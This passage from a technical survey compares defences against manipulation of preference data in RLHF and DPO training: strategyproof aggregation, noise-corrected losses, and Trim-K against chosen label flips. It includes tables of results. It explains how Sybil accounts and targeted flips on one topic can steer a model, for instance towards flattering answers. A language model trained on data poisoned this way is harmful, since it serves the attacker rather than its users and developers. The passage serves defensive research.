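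Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods fail this test. In one example, annotator 1 cares only about the first of two features and annotator 2 only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If annotator 1 falsely claims to dislike the second feature as strongly as annotator 2 likes it, that feature cancels out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. They also prove that a single annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

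Their own method, the pessimistic median, works as follows.

1. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator's labels. The model is a list of weights, one for each known feature of an answer.
2. It draws a region around each list that probably contains the annotator's true weights.
3. It takes the median of each weight across annotators, for every combination of lists that the regions allow.
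4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The guarantee limits how much an annotator can gain by lying:

gain ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of labels per annotator, d the number of features, k the number of annotators and δ the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is small when the annotator's comparisons cover everything the policy might do. An annotator may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain halves when each annotator supplies four times as many labels. The number of features matters just as much. With 200 labels per annotator, √(d/n) is 0.22 for ten features but 4.5 for 4,096, a typical number for the last layer of a 7B model. The bound is probably useless in the second case.

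#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one annotator who misreports while everyone else's labels stay fixed, even if the others are lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not state it for a group of annotators who change their labels together, as one party controlling five accounts can do.

Extending strategyproofness to coalitions would still not stop a Sybil attack. A party that truly wants B gains its advantage by stating that preference from 29 accounts, which a strategyproof rule treats as 29 sincere people.

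Making a method strategyproof can greatly worsen its fit to honest preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any perfectly strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction with k annotators, or 1% with 100. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule in this setting must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

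Their approximate method avoids this limit under two strong assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the policy must be able to adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. This is rarely possible with real answers. For example, adding detail usually adds length. Even under these assumptions, the upper bound on the loss of satisfaction has two parts, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding annotators shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. If the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100, each would have to supply 100 times as many labels to keep the second part constant. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, but the paper's main text reports no experiments that measure it.

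In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine preferences once they are known, leaving aside how to estimate them from noisy labels. They show that two simple rules are strategyproof for a single participant, meaning that no one acting alone can gain by misreporting their preferences. One rule holds a vote on each question and counts only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. The other, random dictatorship, picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences.

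Under random dictatorship, the influence of Sybil accounts grows only in proportion to their number, with no tipping point. If 30% of honest annotators reliably prefer B, the flattering answer, and Sybil accounts backing B make up 5% of all accounts, the chance of following someone who prefers B rises from 30% to 33.5%. However, users would get B 30% of the time even with no attack, while a strongly optimized model trained on pooled labels would almost always give them A.

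### A loss corrected for random mistakes

All the methods above need to know which account supplied each label. A developer who has only the comparisons can change the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumed that each label has the same known chance ε of being the wrong way round. Their corrected loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss of the recorded label − ε × loss of the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

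If the only errors are random flips at rate ε, the corrected loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels. If a fraction q of the recorded labels favours A, training on the corrected loss has the same effect as replacing q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the estimated fraction before the flips. The following table applies this to comparisons in the running example with ε = 0.1 and gives the margin implied by each loss.

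| Comparisons | Honest labels for A | Recorded labels for A | Corrected estimate | Margin with the ordinary loss | Margin with the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 10% flipped at random | 70% | 66% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Target, 40% Sybil share | 70% | 42% | 40% | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| Ordinary comparisons, no false labels | 84% | 84% | 92.5% | 1.66 | 2.51 |

The correction restores the true margin when labels are flipped at random. When an attacker concentrates false labels on one topic, the correction makes the damage worse, because it pushes every fraction further from 50% in whichever direction the majority already leans. It also exaggerates the majority view wherever there were no false labels. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on each flipped label, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering false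 ones, which an attacker can prevent on the topic they target.

The only errors planted in the experiments were random flips. With 40% of labels flipped on a movie-review task, GPT-2 Large trained with the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. On a dialogue task with an assumed flip rate of 10%, Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51% over its starting version, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. In theory, the method also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%.

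### A loss for chosen flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The developer must know an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, but doesn't need account codes or clean labels.

The proofs cover log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and training only adjusts the weights on those features. Flipping a label then changes its contribution to every training step by the same amount, which depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping each label could do. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has flipped them. A softer version keeps them at reduced weight. Either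 version can include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The remaining error in each training step comes from the good comparisons that Trim-K removed and any flips that survived. If N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest potential damage among those that remain, the surviving flips can shift the average step by at most Kδ/(N − K).

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, and the attacker flipped the labels on 48,000 (30%) of them. The attacker chose which labels to flip at random, by their potential for damage, or to steer the model towards a particular policy. The figures below measure how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

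| Method | No attack | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons flipped | Flips towards a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, an earlier method for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

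The noise-corrected loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against flips towards a chosen policy, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. This is the clearest evidence that a method's performance against random errors is a poor guide to its performance against an attack.

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the attack with a chosen policy, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement against this attack, and trimming adds a further 9%. WDPO did slightly better still, although it was designed for a different problem.

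The zeros for Trim-K and the noise-corrected loss in the "no attack" column depend on the developer knowing there was no attack. When Yang and colleagues ran Trim-K on clean data with the assumed number of flips set to 48,000, the distance rose to 0.018.

This defence is harder to justify against smaller attacks. In a second experiment, with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5%, the defence changed the model more than the attack had, leaving it further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did (for example, 0.030 compared with 0.015 on the Reddit data).

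Choosing K is also awkward for a developer who wants to protect against a given number of fake accounts. The developer would have to set K to 1,000 to cover any five accounts in the running example, but under random assignment those accounts would change only about 14 labels. The researchers measured the average distance over many prompts, so they did not test whether Trim-K protects a single topic that makes up 2% of the data.

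### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Attacker it is meant for | Needs account codes | Cost on clean data | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight caps | A few accounts with many labels | Yes | Small if most accounts are below the cap | None in the works above |
| Solidago | Fake accounts with little trust | Yes, plus trust information | Less accurate scores when limits are tight | No language model |
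| Pessimistic median | One annotator who misreports | Yes | Possibly large, and more labels per annotator | None in the main text |
| Noise-corrected DPO | None, only random errors | No | None if the assumed flip rate is zero, otherwise an exaggerated majority view | Llama-2-7B |
| Trim-K | Anyone who flips at most K labels | No | Loss of up to K good comparisons, plus the effect of any penalty | A small network on fixed features |

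None of these tests used a large commercial model, and none simulated Sybil accounts that label honestly except on one subject. Trim-K's small network had one hidden layer of eight units. With 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with a penalty again did better than the penalty alone (0.115 compared with 0.141), but the proofs don't cover such networks.

For the running example, a cap on each payee's weight per topic is the most sensible starting point, because it takes little effort and its effect is easy to predict. The developer can also fit small per-account models on sensitive topics and compare their median margin with the main reward model's. A large gap would be a reason to examine the accounts on that topic, though a strong honest minority can produce one too. The evidence doesn't support making either robust loss the default. A developer who wants to try one should first measure its effect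 on the margins for each topic in a trusted set.
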